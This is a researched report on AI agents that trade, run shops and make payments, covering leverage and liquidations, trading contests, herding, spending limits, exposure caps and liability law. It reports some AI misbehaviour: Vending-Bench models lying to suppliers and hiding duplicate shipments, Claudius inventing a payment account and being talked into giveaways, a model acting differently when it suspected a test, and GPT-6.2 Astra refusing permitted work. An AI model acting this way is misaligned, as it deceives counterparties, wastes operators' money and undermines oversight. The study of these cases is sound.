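At 5x leverage, a price move of about 20% in the wrong direction wipes out the stake. If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is about 1.5% in the calmest markets and 8.6% in the most volatile. Liquidation is therefore about 13 typical daily moves away in the calmest markets and just over two in the most volatile, yet the median agent used the same leverage in both.

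Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the gross loss (the total lost on losing trades, before counting gains).

Volatility explains only part of this, because the liquidation rate stops rising after the third group. The fleet's agents also typically held positions for only about two hours, and a 20% move in that time is rare even in volatile markets. Many of the liquidated positions probably had leverage well above 5x, which a median doesn't show.

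The users' settings explain more. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 (62%) came from agents that followed a momentum strategy, which means buying what has been rising, and had their trading frequency set to the maximum. These agents held about 11% of all positions. Roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of everyone else's. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting held 411 positions and had no liquidations. The maximum-frequency momentum group included 70 agents, so one agent can't account for the result.

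Each step up the five-point risk setting also added about 0.4x of leverage, and when a user named a figure in the instructions, the agent's leverage followed it closely. Recent gains and losses had no comparable effect, so the loss-chasing that Lee and colleagues saw at the slot machine doesn't seem to explain how much leverage these agents used.

Barton and colleagues also tried to make the agents think about the danger by telling them to work out and state the liquidation distance, meaning how far the price could move before the platform closed the position. The agents did this before 45% of their trades, but it didn't change the size of their positions. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Stating the distance probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state it when they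 were already planning an aggressive trade.

### Were the agents exploiting a cap on losses?

Each position in the leveraged fleet had its own margin, which was the most the agent could lose on that position. As with the crypto wallet's borrowed money described earlier, someone else bears part of the loss only if the price jumps past the liquidation point. If a $5,000 position with $1,000 of margin suddenly falls 30%, it loses $1,500, and someone other than the operator must cover the remaining $500.

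When a trader's losses exceed their margin, other traders on some exchanges may have to cover the shortfall through auto-deleveraging, in which the exchange closes profitable positions early. Hyperliquid used this procedure more than 40 times in ten minutes on 10 October 2025, according to *Autodeleveraging* (2025).

An agent trying to exploit the cap on losses would put a little margin behind a highly leveraged position in a market that is likely to jump. The fleet as a whole did not do this, as the correlation between volatility and leverage was −0.001. Positions were somewhat larger in more volatile markets, but median leverage stayed the same, so the agents typically put up more margin there. Users' settings and the agents' inattention to volatility explain this pattern better than any attempt to exploit the cap.

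That doesn't rule out such a pursuit when the money is real. Nobody lost real money in the simulation, so users had little reason to avoid reckless settings, and there was no lender or other trader to harm. The cap also applied to every leveraged position, so there was no uncapped group for comparison.

The simulation also let agents trade at exactly the current price, however large the order, and it liquidated positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid, the real exchange, would have. The same settings would probably cause more liquidations in real trading.

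The unleveraged fleet offers better evidence about users' settings, because its users had their own money at stake. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent spent about 2% of its available ether on a purchase at the lowest trade-size setting and about 95% at the highest. Users who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. The comparison was not randomised, and users who write careful instructions may also be better at other things.

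### A leverage cap that follows volatility

A fixed cap of 5x would have allowed the median position in every market, including the wildest. A cap that falls as volatility rises would keep the risk to the stake roughly constant. To hold every position to the risk of a 5x position in the calmest sixth of markets, the rule would be:

maximum leverage = 5 × 0.308% / hourly volatility

In the wildest sixth, where hourly volatility is 1.752%, this gives:

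5 × 0.308 / 1.752 ≈ 0.9

An agent with a $1,000 stake could hold $5,000 in the calmest markets, where the position would typically gain or lose about $15 an hour. In the most volatile markets, a $5,000 position would typically gain or lose $88 an hour. The cap would reduce the position to about $880, and the typical change to about $15. The agent would then borrow nothing and leave about $120 of its stake unused. The caps for the four groups of markets in between would be about 3.1, 2.2, 1.6 and 1.3 times the stake.

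This is a strict standard. A platform willing to accept the risk of a 5x position in the third group could allow 2x in the most volatile markets. Either rule would also apply to agents whose leverage was far above the median, and these agents probably account for many of the liquidations.

Recent volatility is an imperfect guide to the next few hours, and the rule allows the most leverage when a market has been quiet, which may be just before a crash. If the cap also applied to open positions, lowering it would force agents to sell into a falling market, which could start the spiral described in the section on borrowing. Applying the cap only to new positions avoids this but leaves the old ones exposed.

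Agents can also build up risk by holding several assets that fall together. Five positions at 1x in tokens that move as one are as risky as one position at 5x with the same stake. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) tested language models on a portfolio of 51 stocks. The models gave reasons for holding particular companies but overlooked how closely some stocks moved together, and separate risk software had to cut the positions. Showing models reports on the risks they had taken helped some more than others. A cap on the whole account would need to count related positions together.

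Barton and colleagues recommend that the trading software itself adjust leverage to volatility, because their instructions to the model hadn't worked. They don't report testing this, but they did use past trades to test a simpler hard limit, which automatically closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. This improved the average result by 0.39% of the position, and about 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. The trades still lost money on average, as they did under all 16 exit rules the researchers tried.

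A hard limit also has to be in place when the position opens. During one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. Barton and colleagues therefore want the software to open a position and attach its protective orders in a single step.

Hygentra AI, a company that sells trading agents, reports better results with automatic stops. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, studied 2,627 positions held by four of its agents, 82% of them simulated. The agents chose a maximum loss for each position, and software outside the model closed the position if it reached that loss. Of the gross loss, 97.5% fell within the chosen limits, and the agents did not take on more risk after losing. However, the company was assessing its own product, and a configuration setting had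 turned off the automatic stops for part of August. Stops also don't make a bad strategy profitable, and the busiest agent lost a little on the average trade despite following its rules.

### Contests between models

On one day in July, 86 of the 91 active agents in the leveraged fleet ran on the same model, so it is hard to learn much from that fleet about how models differ. Trading contests allow a better comparison because they put different models in the same situation.

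In Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. The first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that each model's only goal was to maximise profit, although it also saw a measure of its return relative to risk.

Nof1 allowed leverage partly to get results faster and partly to test how well the models managed risk. In early runs, the models had made many small trades and lost their gains to fees, so Nof1 introduced leverage and used the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions.

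In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought bitcoin with 20x leverage. The position was worth about $67,000, six and a half times the value of the whole account. The model set a stop that would limit the loss to about $1,000 if the stop order was filled at the intended price. Nearly 16 hours later, the price reached the model's target and the position closed automatically with a profit of about $1,800 before fees.

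Four of the six models in the contest lost money, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Qwen3 Max made $2,232 and DeepSeek made $489, while GPT-5 lost the most, $6,267. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives somewhat different balances for the four that lost money but agrees on the two that made money and on which model lost the most.

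Qwen3 Max consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's. An operator who picked the top agent from these results would have picked the one that bet the most, like the operator in the earlier example who keeps only the winners. Luck may explain much of the ranking. On 27 October, both Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had doubled their money, but a week later most of that profit was gone. Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and that one short season could not identify the best trader.

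Season 1.5 began on 19 November 2025, according to Struct, a website that tracks betting markets. This time the models traded in several modes. The news site Aigazine lists a baseline, a cautious "Monk Mode", a "Situational Awareness" mode that showed models their rank, and "Max Leverage". Aigazine reported that Grok 4.20 won with $16,171 and that its accounts across the modes placed first, fourth, fifth and seventh. Comparing one model across modes is a better way to study leverage than comparing different models. But each model had only one account per mode, so a single lucky trade could decide the order, and the modes differed in more than their leverage limits.

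The University of Hong Kong ran a similar test with currencies, share indices and precious metals. As HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes, ten models each started with $100,000 and the same leverage settings in April 2026 and traded at live prices. HKU Business School did not specify whether the money was real. After six weeks, returns ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek. (The school names Qwen as the best performer in one place and Kimi K2.5 in another.)

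DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used relatively high leverage, and their accounts fell further in value during the contests. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small, so its gains and losses were small, while Kimi K2.5 managed risk carefully and still did well. Taking more risk did not reliably bring more profit. Users' settings may explain most of the differences among agents that share a model, but these contests suggest that the choice of model also matters, even when settings are the same.

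### Agents that buy and sell together

On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults in the unleveraged fleet bought the token FEET within one hour. At the peak, they made 441 purchases in a minute. Barton and colleagues note that the agents could not communicate. They all saw the same market data, and every purchase increased the trading volume and momentum that later agents saw.

The fleet carried out about 300,000 transactions in 21 days. If half were purchases, spread evenly over 12 tokens, the fleet would have bought each token roughly 25 times an hour. During the rush, it bought FEET at about 60 times that rate.

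The agents also sold together. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. Many of these may just have been busy periods, since the same rough calculation gives about four sales of each token every ten minutes. The largest was clearly more than a busy period, with 438 sales at a typical interval of 9.5 seconds.

The researchers did not isolate a cause. All the agents shared a model and much of their prompt, which might explain the behavior, but human speculators also rush to buy whatever is rising. The agents also didn't always trade in the same direction. Nearly 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when other agents were trading the same token in the opposite direction, although a single opposing trade was enough for a period to count.

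The leveraged fleet provides clearer evidence that shared software can steer agents towards the same assets. Its agents saw a list of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded assets. They chose the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was not on the list but was otherwise similar. If thousands of operators use the same software, its designer can unintentionally concentrate their trades.

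The vaults that rushed into FEET had no debts, so a fall in its price could not force any of them to sell. If agents crowded into a token with borrowed money, a fall in its price could set off a chain of forced sales. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a market in which 400 agents followed the decisions of a language model that sold when prices fell. The agents deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic trading halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed the effect. A simulation can't show how large the effect would be in a real market, where AI agents may hold a much smaller share of the assets.

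### What regulators have said

Financial regulators began to warn about this before there was much evidence from real trading. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) examined the risks of AI to the UK financial system. Firms that use similar models and data may take similar positions and make a sell-off worse, according to PYMNTS's summary, *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. The Bank also thought AI could reduce this herding by improving risk management and making investment strategies more personalized.

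That October, committee member Jonathan Hall told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026, the Bank was planning to test whether herding by AI agents could amplify sell-offs (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

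The committee's own assessment that month was more measured. It judged that agents still had limited use in the most important financial functions, but noted that they could strain markets even if each one worked as intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) also reports a survey of UK financial firms, in which 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The Bank is now working with the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, to study AI portfolio managers in simulated markets.

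In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by trading agents. By September, the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents. Wang and Saxena cite both as reasons for checking whether trading agents have the limits that worked in their simulation.

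### Missing loss limits

One study examined 15 academic designs for trading agents, seven of which came with published code. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or a limit on position size outside the model. As published, none could send orders to a real market either, so a developer who adapted one for real trading would have to write that part and could add limits at the same time. The danger is that developers will copy the design without adding limits.

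A second audit, *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), examined 26 AI systems for trading options, including products offered by brokers. Thirteen could take positions with no upper limit on losses. Of the 22 that could place orders, ten enforced some limit outside the model before a trade, and only four calculated and enforced a maximum loss.

A trader can lose more than its margin on some positions. Suppose an agent with $1,000 in its account receives $200 for selling someone the right to buy 100 shares at $50 each, and the agent owns none of the shares. If the price jumps to $80, the agent must buy the shares for $8,000 and hand them over for $5,000. Minus the $200 it received, it has lost $2,800. The account covers $1,000 of that, and the operator owes the other $1,800. If the operator can't pay, the broker bears the unpaid amount.

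Human traders have exposed clients to losses larger than their account balances. In 2018, a fund that sold options on natural gas told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might also owe their broker money. A broker can prevent such losses by refusing orders that risk them. Alpaca, for instance, rejects options orders that would leave the seller without cover, whether or not an AI agent placed them.

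## AI agents that buy, sell and pay, and the limits on their spending

An agent that runs a shop can lose money without leverage by paying too much for stock, charging too little for it, or promising something it can't deliver. In the experiments so far, the losses have been small, and the operator has borne nearly all of them.

### A shop in an office

In spring 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of its instructions, which warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

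The shop lost money anyway. Employees talked the agent into discounts, and it gave away items including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Its worst loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, which could have cost them money.

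These losses came from error and persuasion, not gambling. An agent that buys a cube for $80 and sells it for $60 is certain to lose $20. The shop's backers bore the loss, and the employees who got cheap cubes benefited. The borrower in the earlier examples took risks at other people's expense, whereas Claudius gave its operator's money to customers who asked for it. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree.

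Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and more shops, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A human also checked every purchase. Anthropic switched to better models at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each change helped.

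Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model and, according to Anthropic, shared many blind spots. An operator who has one agent approve another's spending may therefore get little protection.

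Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try to outwit the agent. They manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A simulated year of selling

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests the same skills in a simulation. A model gets $500 and a vending machine, pays $2 a day for the location, and has a year to make as much money as it can. The run ends if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs tells the model in its instructions that only its final bank balance counts.

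That score leaves out other people's losses, so a model that refuses a customer a $20 refund finishes with $20 more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, which was paying $1.35 for a soda, told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. Claude also refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

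The suppliers and customers were simulated, so nobody lost real money. Still, one would expect this behavior from agents pursuing a score that leaves out other people's losses. The agents pursued it by deceiving people, though, not by taking bigger risks. Deception wasn't necessary for a high score either. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, earned the most, an average of $15,515.

Models may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper describing the benchmark and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it came 12th. Caution in such a test is weak evidence that the model would be cautious with real money.

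### Real shops and real budgets

Andon Labs gave the same model and two others real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test that began on 30 November 2026. Each model started five online businesses. Every business got $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and ran for 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
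|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

The total loss was $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Andon Labs had put up all the money, so no lender bore any of the loss. Much of Fable's loss came from advertising, which may be a sensible risk for a new business. Three days is too short to tell whether it was, because a business pays for advertising before it knows whether customers will come back. An operator who kept only the top-ranked model would have kept the one that sold nothing, and a model that spent nothing would have ranked above all three.

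Gemini 4 Neon also promised customers things it did not yet have. The test's rules required easy refunds, but without that requirement, these promises could have left customers with some of the loss.

Andon Labs' physical shops have lost more. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that within about a month it had spent over $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales. Some of the money went on setting up the café, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee thought it had forgotten its earlier orders once they no longer fitted in the text the model could process at one time.

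*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

In San Francisco, the company gave another agent $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that this agent, too, placed large unnecessary orders. By September the store was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's summary of a visit there. In both shops, the known mistakes look like simple errors, and the operator paid for them.

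### A very large tip, and agents in bank accounts

The largest single loss in this section occurred on 22 February 2026, when a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small crypto tip to a stranger and instead sent everything it held, worth about $250,000 according to the agent. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee had told it to "make no mistakes" and set it up with $50,000 days earlier.

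The stranger gained what the agent's side lost. Since the agent started with $50,000, most of the $250,000 was apparently a recent gain on paper, and the builder had probably put in no more than a fifth of it. The agent lost the money by mistake. It had no reason to risk its whole balance on a tip, because a larger tip would not have brought a larger return.

The October 2026 reports about bank accounts are harder to assess because they don't describe a specific loss. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, relied largely on unnamed sources at large US banks. Most of the cases they described involved the shared logins mentioned earlier. In others, agents contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Banks often couldn't tell whether a customer had asked for what an agent did, so some of the agents that seemed to act independently may have been following instructions.

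Mills did not report that any customer had lost money, and Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Despite its title, TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* found no confirmation that accounts were being emptied on a wide scale. The reports show that banks have trouble controlling access, but they are not evidence that agents take excessive risks.

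Most banks already allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it. That access lets an agent see a balance but not spend it, so an agent that has to buy things needs a looser limit.

### How a payment system limits an agent

Suppose a shopkeeper wants an agent to buy paper cups for no more than $80. The agent might misread an instruction to stay within that amount, so the shopkeeper needs a hard limit.

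One way to set such a limit is with a signed mandate, a digital record of what the shopkeeper has authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company published in September 2025, uses mandates in two ways. If the shopkeeper is present, the process works like this:

1. The agent finds the cups and asks the seller for a final order.
2. The seller signs the order, which fixes the goods and the price.
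3. The shopkeeper checks the order and signs it with a key that the agent does not have.
4. The payment provider checks the signatures before it releases the money.

If the agent or anyone else changes $80 to $800 after step 3, the signature no longer matches and the provider can refuse the payment. If the shopkeeper will be away, they instead sign a description of what the agent may buy, with conditions and an expiry date. This is more convenient but less exact. If the description says "good cups at a fair price", a valid signature doesn't show whether $80 was fair.

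Cards can limit a purchase without the seller having to read a mandate. The card issuer creates a substitute card number, which it might restrict to one use, one seller and $80. When the seller submits the charge, the issuer checks it against those restrictions. Once the purchase goes through, the number is useless to anyone who steals it. Visa and Mastercard both announced versions of this for agents in 2025. Their versions use tokens, which stand in for the real card number and identify the agent using them.

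The x402 protocol, which the crypto company Coinbase released in 2025, is meant for small automatic payments, such as two cents for a page of data. The agent requests the page, and the seller's server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to pay that amount to that address, and the server checks it and delivers the page. Nobody can reuse the authorisation or increase the amount. But the protocol doesn't limit how many authorisations the agent can sign, so the wallet needs its own budget.

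An operator can add further rules to an account, whatever the payment method. Software might check each payment in this order:

1. Is the payee on the approved list?
2. Is the payment below the cap for a single transaction?
3. Would it keep the day's total below the daily cap?
4. If it is above a set threshold, has a human approved it?

Some trading platforms now offer limits like these. Finder reports that Coinbase lets a customer give an agent a separate account with caps on capital and trade size, and that Robinhood requires a separately funded account. Robinhood notifies the customer of each trade, which may help the customer stop the next one. On all five platforms Finder examined, the customer bears the losses.

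A cap of $100 on each transfer would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's $250,000 payment. It would have protected Claudius much less, because Claudius could buy an $80 cube within the cap and then sell it for $60. Preventing that loss would require a rule against selling below cost.

### Many small payments and many copies

A cap on each payment limits the total only if something also limits the number of payments. An agent with a cap of $50 can make 400 payments of $49 and spend $19,600. It might do this because a fraudster keeps sending it small invoices, or because a fault makes it repeat an order. It might also split a $400 purchase into eight payments to finish its task, which would avoid any human approval required above $50.

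| Limit | What happens | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per payment | The agent makes 400 payments of $49 | $19,600 |
| $50 per payment and $200 a day | The agent spends $200 every day for 30 days | $6,000 |
| The same limits for each agent | 100 copies each spend $200 in one day | $20,000 |
| One budget of $1,000 for all copies, with no refill | The copies spend everything | $1,000 |

If an agent has a $200 daily cap that resets at midnight, it can spend $200 just before midnight and another $200 just after. Applying the cap to the last 24 hours instead of the calendar day prevents this.

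Copies are a bigger problem, because an operator can start a hundred as easily as one, and some agents, including those in Andon Labs' test of 15 businesses, can start others themselves. If each copy has its own cap, the total grows with the number of copies. A shared budget solves this if the software sets money aside before each payment. Otherwise, 100 copies could check the budget at the same moment, each find $1,000 left, and each pay $200.

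A shared budget works only for accounts that the same software controls. An operator with accounts at ten platforms may face ten separate caps, and no platform can add them up. Pseudonymous wallets make this harder, because a platform may not know that two of them belong to the same person.

A list of approved payees doesn't close these gaps. If the list includes a large online marketplace, the agent can buy almost anything there, and an approved supplier can still send the same invoice twice.

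### Promises that no payment limit catches

In the second phase of Anthropic's experiment, an employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The chief executive agent responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price was higher, the shop would pay the employee the difference, and if it was lower, the employee would pay the shop.

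Signing this contract would have cost nothing on the day, so every limit in the last two sections would have allowed it. But if onions had risen to $1.50 a pound, the shop would have owed:

400 × ($1.50 − $0.65) = $340

At $3 a pound, the agent would have owed $940, and the contract set no maximum. Another employee stopped the deal by pointing out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures contracts. This is the one clear case in Project Vend of an agent preparing to take an open-ended risk. The agent seems to have overlooked the danger, and it was not trying to leave the loss to someone else.

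Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. At 20 hours a week, a year of that would cost $10,400, but the offer itself involved no payment. (An employee told the agent that it had no authority to hire anyone, and it backed down.)

Ordinary purchases can contain similar promises. If an agent takes out a software subscription at $30 a month with a one-year minimum term, only $30 counts toward a payment cap, but the operator has agreed to pay $360. Blocking the card after the first month stops the payments but doesn't cancel the debt. The lease on the San Francisco store is a larger example. If the rent were $4,000 a month, three years' rent would be $144,000, more than the store's entire $100,000 budget.

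Money coming in can also create debts, as the false invoices in Bottleneck Labs' test would have done if anyone had paid them. A spending limit does not apply to such a debt until someone asks for a refund.

### What a cap on total exposure would count

To cover promises as well as payments, a cap has to apply to everything the operator could still lose because of what the agent has already done. For a small shop, one way to calculate this is:

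exposure = money paid out − money received + unpaid bills + minimum future payments under contracts + refunds customers could demand + the most the shop could lose on price promises

The sum must include the refunds because the money received from those customers has already reduced it. Unsold stock counts as worth nothing, which is cautious but avoids relying on the agent's guess about what it will sell for.

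Suppose an operator sets a limit of $1,000, and an agent wants to sign the onion contract with a maximum market price of $1.50 written into it.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paid out, minus money received ($500 − $300) | $200 |
| Stock delivered but not yet paid for | $150 |
| Subscription, 11 months left at $30 | $330 |
| Refunds customers could demand | $200 |
| **Exposure before the onion contract** | **$880** |
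| Most the shop could lose on the onions | $340 |
| **Exposure after the onion contract** | **$1,220** |

The software should refuse the contract, even though the agent has paid out only $500 and has broken no payment limit. Without the maximum price, the possible loss would be unlimited, and the software should refuse the contract whatever else the agent had done.

The arithmetic is easy, but the numbers are hard to collect because a payment provider sees only payments, and an agent can also make a promise in an email, in a chat or by clicking "I agree". The operator could require the agent to make every contract through one tool, which records the largest possible cost and sends anything unclear to a human. The agent could still make promises by email, however. Software could check emails for promises before they go out, but it would miss some, and a customer may reasonably believe what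 the agent wrote. The next section discusses whether such a promise legally binds the operator.

This cap has to cover all of an operator's agents together, for the same reason a spending budget does. It also can't include harm to strangers, such as the $100,000 accident in the earlier example, because no contract states how large that harm might be. Even with a limit of $1,000, an operator may own too little to pay what it owes.

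### What the limits cost

Spending limits also stop good purchases. An agent that may spend only $50 at a time can't place a large order at a wholesale price, so it may pay more per item, as Claude Fable 5.2 did by choice in the vending simulation. If an agent has to wait until Monday for approval of a $500 order and a 10% discount ends on Sunday, the delay costs $50.

An agent can also apply a limit too strictly. In Andon Labs' test of 15 businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra read a rule about delivering within 24 hours so literally that it turned away paying customers it could have served. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times, although the test did not allow it, as Faisal reports. Refusing terms avoids hidden commitments, but an online business can hardly operate without agreeing to some.

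Human approval can be worth its cost if the reviewer pays attention. Suppose an agent proposes 100 purchases above the threshold. Of these, 95 would each make $20 and five would each lose $200, so approving all of them makes $900. Refusing them all makes nothing. If a person spends $5 worth of time on each and catches four of the five bad ones, the result is:

95 × $20 − 1 × $200 − 100 × $5 = $1,200

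After approving dozens of good purchases in a row, though, the reviewer may start approving purchases by habit. If they catch only one bad purchase, the result falls to $600, which is worse than having no review. In this example, review is worth having only if the reviewer catches at least three of the five bad purchases.

A higher approval threshold would leave fewer purchases to review and might keep the reviewer alert, but it would let larger mistakes through. An operator could instead require approval only for unusual transactions, such as a payment to a new payee, a contract with no maximum cost, or an order of 3,000 gloves for a café with a handful of staff.

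## Who must pay when the agent cannot

Under current US law, an AI agent has no property or legal obligations of its own, so if it breaks a promise or injures someone, the victim has to sue a person or company, usually the operator or the developer.

### Claims against operators and developers

Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent never to offer more than 10% off, and the agent emails a customer an offer of 40% off a $1,000 order. The shopkeeper probably has to honour the offer, and lose $300 more than the instruction allowed, if the customer reasonably took it as genuine. US law has long treated a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and laws in nearly every state recognise contracts that software makes without human review. The instruction makes no difference, because the customer couldn't see it. A court would be much less likely to enforce an offer of the whole order for $1, or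 one that the customer had tricked the agent into making.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. As *Law at the Speed of AI* recounts, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument.

A stranger harmed by the agent has no contract to rely on and usually has to show that someone was negligent. The operator might reply that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that this defence should fail, because courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened, and published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions. But an operator who took reasonable care may owe nothing, and then the victim bears the loss even if the operator is rich.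 Whether operators should face strict liability instead is an open question.

The victim can also sue the developer for negligence or under product liability, which makes producers pay for harm from defective products. US courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product, a service or something else, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). An EU directive counts software as a product and requires courts to consider the software's ability to keep learning after the sale. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a lender or customer who has only lost money.

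Some claims against AI companies have reached court. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US court let a job applicant argue that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Neither case has established that a developer must pay when a customer's agent loses or misuses money.

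### Laws against blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". They may still dispute what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it, or argue that someone else was at fault, so the law does not make them automatically liable. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, presents the law as a guardrail that will hold up as the technology evolves, but the law does not ensure that defendants have enough money to pay damages.

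Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI. Tennessee's House passed its bill by 93 votes to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). AI Frontiers points out that these bans change little immediately, because AI systems already lacked rights and duties. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later.

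Bills in Ohio and Missouri would go further, though neither state was among the four with a ban in September 2026. Both would bar AI systems from serving as a company's director or manager. The Missouri House's *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* would also void any attempt to blame only an AI system, but it would spare developers and operators punitive damages if they had followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

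The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would let a victim pursue a parent company if someone had "intentionally undercapitalized" an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages. The victim would have to prove intent, which is hard when the subsidiary rents its model and computers and so needs little money anyway.

### An empty company behind the agent

A victim who wins in court may still collect nothing. The agent in the checking example has a 5% chance each year of doing $100,000 of harm, or 1% if the owner spends $2,000 worth of time checking its work. Suppose the owner puts $3,000 into a company that runs the agent. The agent brings in $6,000 a year, and the owner withdraws the money as it arrives.

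After an accident, the victims collect $3,000. The owner abandons the company, pays perhaps $200 to register another, puts in $3,000 and starts the same agent again. If nobody can reach the owner's other assets, the owner's average yearly income is:

Without checking: $6,000 − 5% × $3,200 = $5,840

With checking: $6,000 − $2,000 − 1% × $3,200 = $3,968

The owner skips the checking, although with it the agent would be worth $3,000 a year to everyone together, compared with $1,000 without it.

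In the section on borrowing, future earnings discouraged a gamble because bankruptcy would have destroyed them, but here the owner can still earn them after bankruptcy. When an ordinary firm collapses, its staff leave and take much of its know-how with them. The agent's owner can copy its instructions and records into a new company within minutes. Only the customers and the old company's reputation are harder to move.

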